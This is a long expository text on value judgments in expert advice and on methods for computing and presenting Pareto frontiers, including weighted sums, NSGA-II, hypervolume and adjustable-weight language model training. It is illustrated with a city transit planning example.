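Philosophers argued in the 1950s over a similar division of labour, in which scientists supply the facts and other people supply the values. The philosopher Heather Douglas notes wide agreement that values belong in choosing research projects and using the results. The dispute is about the stages in between. Someone could accept that planners make value judgments when they choose objectives and limits, but still hold that estimating the cost of a tunnel involves none.

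Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the middle stages involve them too:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

An engineer who enters £6 billion as the cost of design C has accepted a hypothesis about the ground under the city. Whether a quick survey is enough evidence for that hypothesis depends partly on how much harm an overrun would do, just as we would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

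Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus, which a doctor could give to a child or a vet could give to a pet monkey.

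Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose tests make it 99% likely that the batch is safe. Count the benefit of a safe dose as 1, and the harm of a bad one as 1,000 for the child and 50 for the monkey. The expected values are:

Child: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

Monkey: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49

The vet should use the batch, but the doctor should not. A scientist who only declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will therefore mislead one of them, while one who reports the 99% figure gives both something they can use. The same reasoning applies to presenting a frontier, since a thrifty council and an impatient one can use the same list of designs.

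Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and so still makes a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the weightiest against his view. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics present Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probability. He thought these difficulties might be fatal to his proposal, but that the idea that scientists accept hypotheses would fail even so.

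In the transit case, Jeffrey's advice helps up to a point. The engineers can tell the council that C has a 10% chance of costing £10.5 billion, and the council can decide how much that matters. But the 10% comes from a geological model that somebody judged good enough to use. The engineers could report the uncertainty in that model too, but each added layer of uncertainty would make the report longer, and at some stage they have to stop and give the council something it can read.

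Later philosophers pressed this practical difficulty. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of the case concerns the form in which advisers have to report their results. For instance, if a council's risk register allows only "low", "medium" and "high", an engineer whose estimate falls between two categories has to consider which error would be worse. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, adds an ethical objection to hedging, which means reporting uncertainty in place of a firm conclusion. Scientists who hedge may be leaving others to make a judgment that they ought to offer themselves. A cost estimate of "£4 billion to £12 billion" may be honest, but it leaves councillors to guess about tunnels, which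 the engineers understand far better.

### Mapping climate policy

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, describes its reports as relevant to policy but never prescriptive. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, proposed a way to achieve this. Assessors would be mapmakers who chart several policy pathways and their consequences, and governments would be navigators who choose among them. For example, assessors might set out the costs, risks and side effects of warming limits of 1.5°C, 2°C and 3.5°C instead of recommending one. Edenhofer was at the time co-chair of the IPCC working group on cutting emissions, which already followed this model to some extent.

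This resembles presenting a frontier, but Edenhofer and Kowarsch do not claim that the map is free of values. They draw on the American philosopher John Dewey to argue that people can judge a goal only in light of what it takes to reach it. They therefore reject the idea that politicians can fix the objectives first and leave experts to find the means.

Their example starts with the aim of keeping warming below 2°C at the lowest cost. Governments tax carbon and subsidize renewable energy, and the cheapest route relies heavily on crops grown for fuel. Growing those crops takes land, which can raise food prices and cause new emissions when farmers clear or convert it. Governments then have to add food security to their objectives, and may even reconsider the 2°C target. Similarly, the transit council might learn from a first frontier that every fast design demolishes the same neighbourhood,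 and ask the planners to start again with preserving homes as an objective.

No assessment can cover every pathway, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's warning that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They would involve policymakers and other affected groups in choosing the pathways, and include some that reflect opposing political views. They expect the work to be slow and expensive, and they expect some governments to resist any study of how their own policies turned out.

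*Climate science advice and values*, a 2024 thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, argues that leaving the final choice to governments does not escape Rudner's argument. Every pathway depends on estimates that somebody judged good enough to include, so the pathways governments receive already contain those judgments.

Many pathways that meet strict temperature limits rely on technologies to remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later this century, though hardly any of the necessary capacity exists. Beck and Mahony (2018) argue in *The politics of anticipation* that producing such pathways is itself political, because they can shape what governments regard as possible. Other critics object that nearly all the pathways assume continued economic growth, so a government interested in a low-growth future has few to compare.

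These objections would refute a claim of neutrality, but Edenhofer and Kowarsch do not make one. The objections are also partly an argument for better maps. Modellers can add low-growth pathways and show the cost of meeting a target with little carbon removal. But someone still has to notice what is missing and have enough influence to get it included.

Presenting a frontier therefore lets people see their options before deciding how much of one objective to give up for another, but other judgments must still be made before the frontier is computed. If a council votes only at the end, it controls the weights, but its planners control the measures, limits, candidates and forecasts. To take back some of that control, the council could ask for several frontiers: one for mean journeys and one for the worst-served tenth, one for ten years of running costs and one for thirty, and one with the £5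 billion ceiling. Design B is on all five, although no weighted sum would choose it in the original comparison. Adding design F to the candidates removes B from the original frontier.

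## How the frontier is computed

With only five designs, software can find the frontier by comparing every pair. But if the city has 40 possible station sites, each either used or left empty, there are about a trillion possible networks, and simulating the passengers on one of them might take an hour. The software can't check them all, so it has to search only some of them, and different search methods find different parts of the frontier.

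### Repeated weighted sums

The simplest method minimizes a weighted sum of the objectives, then repeats with different weights. It takes the objectives, the feasibility constraints and a list of weightings, and returns the best option for each weighting. Each run has a single objective, the weighted sum, so ordinary optimization software can handle it.

If the planners try nine evenly spaced weights on cost, from 0.1 to 0.9, they get design D five times, C three times and A once. Miettinen and Hakanen warn that evenly spaced weights need not produce evenly spaced options.

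None of the nine weightings returns B, and no other weighting would either. To see why, give each minute of journey time a weight of 1 and each billion pounds a weight of w, so that a design's score is w × cost + time. B costs £4 billion and takes 44 minutes, so:

B scores at least as well as A if 4w + 44 ≤ 2w + 50, which means w ≤ 3.

B scores at least as well as C if 4w + 44 ≤ 6w + 30, which means w ≥ 7.

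B cannot beat both A and C, because it beats A only if a minute is worth at least £333 million and beats C only if a minute is worth at most £143 million.

On a chart of cost against time, a straight line from A to C passes through 40 minutes at £4 billion. B takes 44 minutes at that cost, so it lies on the slower side of the line. No weighting would pick B unless it took 40 minutes or less. Options that some weighted sum would pick are *supported*, and frontier options like B that none would pick are *unsupported*.

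If a problem is convex, every frontier option is supported, so some weighting will find it, though that weighting may have to give an objective zero weight. Roughly, a problem is convex if any two plans can be blended and the blend does at least as well on every objective as the average of the two. Choices between whole designs are usually not convex, because designs such as A and C can't be blended. Convexity is also hard to check when a simulation produces the objective values.

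Every option the method returns is on the frontier, as long as all the weights are positive and the optimizer finds the true minimum. But a council that sees only A, C and D could easily conclude that there are no worthwhile options between £2 billion and £6 billion.

### Sweeping a budget

The *epsilon-constraint method* minimizes one objective and turns the others into limits. With two objectives, it solves

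minimize f₁(x) subject to f₂(x) ≤ ε,

where ε (epsilon) is the limit. With a ceiling of £5 billion on cost, minimizing journey time returns B. To find the whole frontier, the planners can start without a ceiling and then repeatedly require something cheaper than the last result:

| Ceiling on cost | Fastest design | Cost (£ billion) | Mean journey (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | D | 9 | 26 |
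| Below £9 billion | C | 6 | 30 |
| Below £6 billion | B | 4 | 44 |
| Below £4 billion | A | 2 | 50 |
| Below £2 billion | None | – | – |

Here the ceiling is used only to search, unlike the finance department's £5 billion limit, which removed C and D from the council's options.

Some set of limits will return each frontier option, whether or not the problem is convex. The method can still miss options if the limits are too far apart. For example, ceilings of £3 billion, £6 billion and £9 billion return A, C and D but again miss B. With a third objective, the planners need a grid of limits, so the number of runs grows quickly.

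Ties can also cause trouble. Suppose another design takes 44 minutes, the same as B, but costs more, at £5 billion. With a £5 billion ceiling, the software might return this design even though B dominates it. The planners can prevent this with a second run that minimizes cost among designs taking 44 minutes or less.

A third formula keeps the weights but adds nothing up. *Tchebycheff scalarization* (also spelled Chebyshev) measures how far an option falls short of the best value of each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and looks only at the largest. *Divide and Learn* (2026) writes it as

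minimize maxᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ(x) − zᵢ*|,

where zᵢ* is usually the best value of objective i. The best values in the transit case are £2 billion and 26 minutes. With a weight of 6 per billion pounds and 1 per minute, the two formulas disagree:

| Design | Weighted cost shortfall | Time shortfall | Larger of the two | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 24 | 24 | 62 |
| B | 12 | 18 | 18 | 68 |
| C | 24 | 4 | 24 | 66 |
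| D | 42 | 0 | 42 | 80 |
| E | 30 | 8 | 30 | 76 |

The weighted sum returns A, and the Tchebycheff formula returns B. *Divide and Learn* uses weighted sums for route planning and packing problems, and the Tchebycheff formula for designing hardware and software together, where frontiers are often not convex.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms work on a population of options at once. They need only a way to evaluate each option, so they can be used with almost any simulation. Deb and colleagues introduced NSGA-II in 2002, and Zheng and Doerr (2022) describe it in *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* as by far the dominant such algorithm in practice. The outline below slightly simplifies the version in *Running Time Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022).

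```
Input:  objectives, population size N, number of rounds
P = N random options
repeat for each round:
    choose parents from P, favouring the better of two picked at random
    Q = N new options, made by combining pairs of parents
        and then changing a few details at random
    R = P and Q together
    rank 1 = options in R that nothing in R dominates
    rank 2 = options that nothing dominates once rank 1 is removed
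    (and so on until every option has a rank)
    P = empty
    add whole ranks to P, best first, while they fit within N
    fill the remaining places from the next rank,
        taking the options with the largest crowding distance
Output: P
```

For the city with 40 sites, each option is a string of 40 zeros and ones, and combining two parents means taking the first part of one string and the rest of the other.

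*Crowding distance* measures how isolated an option is. For each objective, the algorithm divides the gap between the option's two neighbours by the full range, then adds the results. It gives the options at the two ends an infinite distance, so they always stay. Suppose the algorithm can keep only three of A, B, C and D. B's neighbours are A and C, which gives 4/7 + 20/24, or about 1.40. C's neighbours are B and D, which gives 5/7 + 18/24, or about 1.46. The algorithm drops B because it is slightly more crowded than C.

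Zheng and Doerr found a flaw in this step that Kukkonen and Deb had already noticed in 2006. NSGA-II calculates the distances once and then removes all the surplus options. If two neighbours are both crowded, it may remove both, although removing the first would have made the second worth keeping. Zheng and Doerr tested the algorithm on a simple artificial problem with 602 points on its frontier. With room for 301, 151 or 76 options, it regularly left gaps of about 8, 15 and 26 points, while even spacing would leave gaps of 3, 5 and 9. Recalculating the distances after every removal reduced the gaps to 3, to 5 or 6, and to about 11. They also proved that this change keeps the largest gap within a small constant factor of the minimum once the search has found both ends of the frontier. *Proven Approximation Guarantees in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports that a rival algorithm,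 SPEA2, avoids the problem by using the distances to all other options.

NSGA-II can also discard frontier points it has already found. *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2021) proves that this cannot happen on the same artificial problem if the population is at least four times the size of the frontier. Planners cannot easily apply that rule, because they don't know the size of the frontier before they search. Results like these explain why the algorithm fails and how to improve it, but they don't guarantee how it will perform on a real transit network.

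Another family of evolutionary algorithms uses *decomposition*, which creates many single-number problems, each with its own weights, and works on them together. *Harmony Harness* (2026) applies this to the software that surrounds a language model and lets it act as an agent. Each problem uses the Tchebycheff formula, so a new version cannot make up for its worst shortfall by improving on something else. In one test, the frontier held two versions in early rounds, but by the last round a single version was best on both objectives, so there was no tradeoff left to decide.

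### Scoring an approximate frontier

Researchers most often compare the frontiers that different methods produce by their *hypervolume*. This is the size of the region that a frontier's options dominate, measured out to a chosen *reference point* that is worse than all of them.

Take a reference point of £10 billion and 60 minutes. Between £2 billion and £4 billion, the best affordable design is A, which is 10 minutes faster than the reference point, so this strip has an area of 2 × 10 = 20. The other strips belong to B, C and D:

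2 × 10 + 2 × 16 + 3 × 30 + 1 × 34 = 176

Without B the total is 164, so a search that missed B would still score 93% of the maximum, even though B is the design that a council with £5 billion to spend would want.

The score also depends on the reference point. With a reference cost of £10 billion, leaving out D lowers the score by only 4 points, while leaving out B lowers it by 12. With a reference cost of £20 billion, leaving out D lowers the score by 44 points, while leaving out B still lowers it by only 12. The choice of reference point therefore partly determines which omissions count as serious.

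Other scores count the options or measure how evenly they are spread. Some measure the distance to the true frontier, but that frontier is usually known only for artificial test problems.

### Costly simulations

If each simulation takes an hour, even an evolutionary algorithm with a population of 100 would need more than four days for a single round. Engineers often use a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model that predicts what the simulation would report. The usual procedure has four steps:

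1. Run the full simulation on a small, varied set of options.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results.
3. Search for the frontier using the surrogate's predictions.
4. Run the full simulation on the most promising or uncertain options, add the results to the data, and return to step 2.

Some values on the resulting frontier come from the simulation, and others may be only predictions. The search can favour options whose predictions are too optimistic. Suppose 20 designs all cost £6 billion and really take 30 minutes, and the surrogate's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The design with the lowest predicted time will, on average, be predicted to take about 26 minutes. Step 4 corrects this because the full simulation would give 30 minutes.

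Sometimes step 4 is impossible, and the search has to rely on a fixed set of past results. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) studies this situation and notes that the surrogate's error cannot be eliminated without evaluating the real function again. A guarantee about the search then applies to the surrogate's frontier, which may differ from the real one.

### Learning a set of policies

Some problems call for a policy, such as a rule for when trains should wait for late connections, instead of a fixed design. Reinforcement learning software finds policies by trying actions and learning which ones lead to more reward. When there are several objectives, each action earns a separate reward for each objective, and the aim is to find a set of policies with different tradeoffs.

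One approach trains a new policy for every weighting of the objectives. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) used weights in steps of 0.1, which required 11 training runs for two objectives and 64 for three. The paper compares this approach with Pareto Q-learning, which learns many policies in a single run. For each situation and action, Pareto Q-learning keeps every combination of future rewards that no other combination dominates. This avoids choosing weights, but the stored tables take so much memory that the method scales badly.

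In one of Shah and Jeewa's tests, a simulated submarine had to collect valuable treasure in as few moves as possible, but the more valuable treasure was farther away. The weighted methods and Pareto Q-learning ended with similar hypervolumes, though Pareto Q-learning reached them much sooner. Shah and Jeewa conclude from their experiments that the weighted methods often lose solutions they have already found and tend to favour certain regions of the frontier. Similar hypervolumes are therefore weak evidence that two methods offer the same choices.

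The Tchebycheff formula can in theory reach unsupported policies, but it is harder to use in learning than in choosing among finished designs. Shah and Jeewa note that it is not guaranteed to arrive at a frontier policy. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, report that the formula often makes neural network training unstable. They use a smoothed version and make it smoother when the objectives pull the network in opposite directions. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) also got its most reliable hypervolumes from a smoothed version when frontiers were far from convex, but had to estimate the best value of each objective during training.

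Unsupported policies matter less if only long-run averages count. A rail operator that uses one timetable on even dates and another on odd dates gets average results halfway between the two. Alternating this way does at least as well as an unsupported policy, but passengers who travel on the bad days may not care about the average.

### Language models with adjustable weights

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to finish training a language model. A separate *reward model*, trained on judgments of earlier answers, scores each new answer, and the training adjusts the language model to score higher. If one reward model measures helpfulness and another measures harmlessness, somebody has to decide how much weight each score gets. The direct way to get a frontier is to train a separate language model for every weighting, which is very expensive.

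Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found a cheaper way. They trained one copy of the model for each reward and then averaged the copies' parameters, the numbers that determine how a network behaves:

parameters = λ × (copy trained for reward 1) + (1 − λ) × (copy trained for reward 2)

Moving λ from 0 to 1 produces a range of models without further training. This works because both copies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Rame and colleagues compared averaging with the direct method on two summarization tasks, using a version of hypervolume in which lower is better. Averaging was slightly worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). They point out that the true frontier is unknown, since better data or training could improve every model.

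Later tests show that averaging is only approximate. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained models at several weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, averaged neighbouring pairs of models, and compared the results with models trained directly for the weights in between. They found no detectable difference in five of ten comparisons. But when helpfulness had 90% of the weight, the averaged model's helpfulness score was far from that of the directly trained model.

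Newer methods train a single model to respond to different weights. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) put the weights into the prompt, for example as "80% harmless, 20% helpful", and rewarded the model according to those weights. Training shifts toward the weightings that the model currently handles worst. When someone asked which animals they could hunt for fun, the model listed animals with full weight on helpfulness, added advice about licences and local laws with equal weights, and refused with full weight on harmlessness. The method had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives in their main comparison. On one task it took about 9 hours of processor time, compared with 19 for rewarded soups and 102 for eleven separately trained models.

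Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, instead add a small set of extra parameters, an *adapter*, for each objective. They train the adapters together in many different mixtures, and the user's weights set the mixture. These are some of their results for helpfulness and harmlessness on two open models, with higher hypervolumes being better:

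| Method | Training runs | Hypervolume, Qwen3.5-9B | Hypervolume, Olmo 3 7B | Range of helpfulness scores, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters trained together | 1 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1.93 |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Averaging separately trained adapters | 2 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Routing among trained adapters | 3 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Five separately trained models | 5 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

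The last column shows how far the average helpfulness score moved as the weights changed. Putting the weights in the prompt had little effect here, though it worked well for Lee and colleagues. The results don't directly conflict, because Karouzos and Aletras used different base models and a different prompt-based method. Lee and colleagues also found that prompting without the special training barely changed the answers. *MATO* (2026) similarly found that prompting alone gave good scores but a poorly spread frontier.

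Karouzos and Aletras compared jointly trained adapters at equal weights with ten separately trained models on Qwen3.5-9B. The adapters beat all ten on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so training a separate model for every weighting does not reliably show the best possible results.

These frontiers plot averages over many prompts, and individual answers may not follow them. Karouzos and Aletras give the example of a question about manipulation in marketing. With equal weights, the answer scored 5.7 for helpfulness and 5.8 for harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, the answer scored 8.0 and 7.8. Equal weights were a reasonable compromise on average, but they produced a dominated answer to this question.

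### Who sets the weights

As with self-driving cars, engineers of other systems often fix the weights before anyone sees a frontier. Ceyhan, of the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, writes in *ParetoChat* (2026) that people commonly combine the objectives into one number before optimization begins. Managers can say what they want in words, but someone has to turn that into weights whose effects are hard to predict. *Individual Minima-Informed Multi-Objective Model Predictive Control for Fixed Point Stabilization* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, 2025) describes the same practice in control engineering, where software repeatedly recalculates how to run a machine. Fixed weights don't adapt when conditions change, but computing a new frontier at every step with an evolutionary algorithm is often too slow.

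Research on adjustable language models usually assumes that the user will set the weights, but the developer first decides which reward models to use and how far the user can change the weights. Karouzos and Aletras warn that a user could get more harmful answers by reducing the weight on harmlessness, and they recommend that developers test the available settings and restrict them where necessary. Tsoi and Dönmez think that the people affected should decide which tradeoffs a system offers, but leave open how.

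Tsoi and Dönmez also found that, in one dataset, training for helpfulness and correctness together improved both at every weighting they tried. Offering users a choice between the two would suggest a conflict that did not exist.

### Errors the decision maker cannot see

A gap in a computed frontier may mean that no good options exist there or that the software didn't search there. Exact optimization software can distinguish the two because it also calculates a *bound*. When it searches for the fastest network under £5 billion, the bound is a journey time that no network within that budget can beat. If the best network found takes 44 minutes and the bound is 44, the search is complete. If the planners stop the search early, when the bound is still 41, they can tell the council that any faster network within the budget would save at most three more minutes. Evolutionary algorithms normally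 don't provide such a bound.

They may also present an option as efficient when it isn't. If a search misses C, for instance, E looks like a frontier design. More generally, Miettinen and Hakanen point out that evolutionary methods may return options that are undominated only within the current population. Running the search several times from different starting points may reveal some of these mistakes, but agreement between the runs does not prove that the frontier is right.

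Simulation errors can mislead the council even if the search is perfect. If C's journeys took 35 minutes instead of the simulated 30, E would belong on the frontier, but the software would already have discarded it. A cautious analyst would therefore keep options that fall short of the frontier by less than the simulation's likely error. The mathematical guarantees for weighted sums and budget limits don't protect against these errors, because they depend on the simulated values being correct.

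Reward models are a similar source of error for language models. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and every model scored worse than the starting model on the second objective, whether that was honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. This looked like a conflict with helpfulness, but the models were also writing very long, repetitive answers. When the researchers limited repetition, the answers became less than half as long and the scores for both objectives rose. Tsoi and Dönmez could not tell whether the answers had improved or the reward model was biased against repetition, but much of the apparent conflict had come from how the models generated text.

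A useful check is to score the finished options with a measure that the search never used. Lee and colleagues did this with new reward models. Their method stayed ahead, but the frontier of an earlier method, which had looked good under the original reward models, collapsed. A city could similarly run its frontier designs through a second passenger simulation, built by a different team, before the council votes.

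## What happens as the number of objectives grows

The council could reasonably ask about seven objectives: building cost, running cost, mean journey time, journey time for the worst-served tenth, noise, carbon emissions and homes demolished. That many would not be unusual. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) mentions engineers who used eight to design control systems for aircraft engines. But each new objective makes it harder for one design to dominate another, and most of the designs may soon be on the frontier.

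### Why dominance stops filtering

Ignoring ties, the first of two randomly chosen designs has a one-in-two chance of beating the second on any single objective. If a design's results on different objectives are independent, the first has a 1/2ᵏ chance of winning on all k objectives, which it must do to dominate the second. The second is equally likely to dominate the first, so the probability that one dominates the other is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

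Similar reasoning gives the size of the frontier. Write V(n, k) for the average number of non-dominated designs among n random ones.

1. Set aside the design that does worst on the last objective. It can't dominate anything, so the other n − 1 designs have the same frontier without it, with V(n − 1, k) members on average.
2. Every other design beats it on the last objective, so it is on the frontier only if nothing dominates it on the remaining k − 1 objectives.
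3. Because the objectives are independent, it is an ordinary random design as far as those k − 1 objectives are concerned. Its chance of being undominated on them is V(n, k − 1)/n.

Adding the two parts gives

V(n, k) = V(n − 1, k) + V(n, k − 1)/n,

with V(n, 1) = 1 and V(0, k) = 0. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) reaches an equivalent result by taking the options one at a time and counting those that no earlier option dominates. For 1,000 options, the formula gives these averages:

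| Objectives | Pairs that dominance orders | Non-dominated options out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 28.8 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 76.5 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 157.5 |
| 6 | 3.1% | 269.6 |
| 7 | 1.6% | 401.5 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 537.0 |
| 9 | 0.4% | 661.5 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 765.2 |

Vamplew and colleagues raised the case of a system with one objective for each of Schwartz's ten basic values, which would be in the last row if those values were independent. Even there, each option is dominated by about one other on average (999/1,024). But 765 of the 1,000 options are not dominated at all, because the dominated options are the 235 that do badly on almost every objective.

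Mathematicians often estimate the number of undominated options with a shorter formula, (ln n)ᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!, which is accurate when the number of options is enormous and the number of objectives stays fixed. It is inaccurate for realistic lists, giving 99 for 1,000 options and ten objectives. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) studies what happens when the number of objectives grows too, and proves that dominance effectively stops removing options once there are more than about 2 × log₂ n objectives. For 1,000 options the threshold is about 20 objectives, where on average only one option is dominated. For the trillion possible networks on 40 station sites, it is about 80.

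Allmendinger and colleagues found much the same pattern in artificial test problems with about 1,000 options each. Fewer than 5% of the options were on the frontier with two objectives, about half with seven, and over 99% with twenty. They also drew random populations of different sizes, and over 90% of each population was non-dominated when there were 12 or more objectives. This is a problem for NSGA-II because almost the whole population would share the first rank, so which options survive would depend on crowding distance.

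Asking for weights scales much better, since ten objectives need only ten weights, though ten are harder to judge than two. Some methods avoid asking for weights directly by asking how each pair of objectives compares, which takes 45 questions for ten objectives. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the number of questions grows quadratically.

### Correlated objectives

Real objectives are rarely independent. Two objectives that always rank the designs in the same order count as one for dominance, while two that always rank them in opposite orders put every design on the frontier. That is why entering closing time as both hours of service and hours of evening noise kept every closing time available. The original transit designs are somewhere in between. If the two objectives were independent, an average of 2.3 out of five random designs would be on the frontier, but the city has four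 because faster systems tend to cost more.

In *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012) built test problems with 262,144 options and varied the correlation between objectives. With five objectives, the frontier contained roughly 26,000 options, about one in ten, at a correlation of −0.2, but only about three at correlations near +1. With two objectives, it never contained more than about 26 options, even when the objectives were in direct conflict. A list of 100 options could hold the whole five-objective frontier only when the correlation was above 0.5.

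Many objectives can't all conflict strongly with one another. If low cost conflicts with speed, and speed conflicts with quiet, then low cost and quiet tend to go together. When every pair of k objectives has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five objectives. Verel and colleagues show that even mild conflict at that level produces a huge frontier. Weighted sums are more useful when objectives strongly agree, because at a correlation of 0.9 nearly every frontier option was supported, meaning that it was the best option under some weighted sum.

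### From 139 options to 16

Obayashi, Kawagoe and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery*, while looking for promising gaps in aerodynamics research. They arranged 99 papers on a map by the similarity of their text, then scored 441 evenly spaced points on it. A point scored well if several fields of research met there, it was neither too close to existing papers nor too far from them, topics changed quickly around it, and plenty of nearby literature supported it. Two more scores measured how far statistical models could be trusted there.

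With all six scores as objectives, 139 of the 441 points were non-dominated. Six independent objectives would have left about 164, so 139 was not unusual, but it was too many to be useful. The researchers cut the objectives to four, which left 19 points. They then removed three that had scored zero for novelty, leaving 16.

Four independent objectives would have left about 55 points, so the fall to 19 also reflects how the remaining scores were related. The researchers moved the two statistical scores from objectives to checks on the finished list, and they replaced the score for where fields meet with a stricter one.

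The researchers had a sensible reason for the cut. The statistical scores measure how much confidence to place in a candidate, while the other four measure how desirable it is. Reliability also overlapped with support from nearby papers and drew the search towards crowded parts of the map. But the researchers made this distinction after finding that 139 points were too many, and the cut removed a point whose main merit was its reliability. If the transit planners moved noise from the objectives to a list of later checks, the quietest design could disappear in the same way.

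### Approximate frontiers

Another approach is to keep all the objectives but ignore small differences. With a tolerance of 10%, every feasible option has a counterpart on the approximate frontier that is at most 10% worse on each objective. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* (2000) that a reasonably small approximate frontier exists under very general conditions, even when the exact frontier is enormous.

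We can see why by dividing the range of every objective except one into bands, with the top of each band 10% above the bottom. Together, the bands form a grid of boxes. In each box, we keep only the option that does best on the remaining objective. That option is at least as good as the others in its box on that objective and within 10% of them on the rest.

If the worst value of each objective is ten times the best, 25 bands are enough to cover it. The approximate frontier then needs at most 25ᵏ⁻¹ options: 25 for two objectives, 625 for three and 390,625 for five. These are upper limits, and many boxes will be empty. Increasing the tolerance to 25% still only lowers the limit for five objectives to 14,641. As *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) summarizes the result, the size of the approximate frontier is polynomial in the size of the problem and in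 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance, but exponential in the number of objectives.

Diakonikolas and Yannakakis (2008), in *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems*, add that a polynomial number of options is still too many to show anyone. Somebody planning a trip wants to compare a few routes, however large the map is. For route planning and similar problems with two objectives, they give an efficient method that returns at most twice as many options as necessary. They also prove that guaranteeing a smaller multiple is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly on every large problem. With three objectives, no efficient general method can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible size unless it may also loosen the tolerance.

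The tolerance is a judgment about which differences matter. With a tolerance of 16%, designs A and C can represent the whole transit frontier. A stands in for B because it is cheaper and only 14% slower, and C stands in for D because it is cheaper and only 15% slower. But a council that values a minute at £800 million should build D, which this list leaves out. The method also treats a 16% difference in cost and a 16% difference in time as equally unimportant, and the council may not agree.

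### Dropping and grouping objectives

Some objectives can be removed without changing the frontier. Malinowska and Torres (2007), in *A Computational Approach to Essential and Nonessential Objective Functions*, call these nonessential. The simplest case is an objective that is a weighted sum of others, with no negative weights. If building cost and running cost are already objectives, adding the thirty-year total doesn't change the frontier, because any design that is at least as good as another on both costs is also at least as good on the total.

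In other cases, whether an objective is essential depends on which options are available. One of Malinowska and Torres's examples has two quantities, x₁ and x₂, and four objectives to maximize: x₁ + 3x₂, 2x₁ + x₂, 3x₁ and −3x₁ − x₂. When x₁ and x₂ can each be anything from 0 to 1, the last objective is essential. When they have to add up to 1, it is nonessential, because the first three already conflict so much that every option is on the frontier.

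An objective that doesn't change the frontier may still matter to people choosing from it. In the example, someone who cares most about the last objective needs to know its value for each option. Planners can therefore leave a nonessential objective out of the dominance test, but they should still show its values to the council.

Exact redundancy is uncommon, and dropping an objective that only correlates strongly with another is riskier than dropping one that is exactly redundant. Suppose that mean journey times and those of the worst-served tenth nearly always rise and fall together. Dropping the second measure would mainly affect the few designs that break this pattern, which may be the ones that most deserve debate. Design B, for example, serves outlying districts much better than its average suggests.

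Planners can also merge several objectives into one. With building cost, running cost and mean journey time as separate objectives, all five designs are on the frontier. If the thirty-year total replaces the two costs, A drops off the frontier, as before. This total is a weighted sum that counts £1 a year of running costs as much as £30 of building costs, but the council may find that rate much easier to agree on than the value in pounds of a minute of journey time.

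When scores have no natural total, somebody has to choose how to combine them. Obayashi and colleagues scored whether research fields met at a point on a map, using three different ways of dividing up the map. They combined the three scores with the harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low, because they wanted boundaries that showed up in all three divisions. One point scored 0.84, 0.43 and 0.24, which gives an ordinary average of 0.50 but a harmonic mean of 0.39. The choice had little effect in this study, since the harmonic mean gave 19 non-dominated points and the ordinary average gave 20.

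### Capping the tradeoffs

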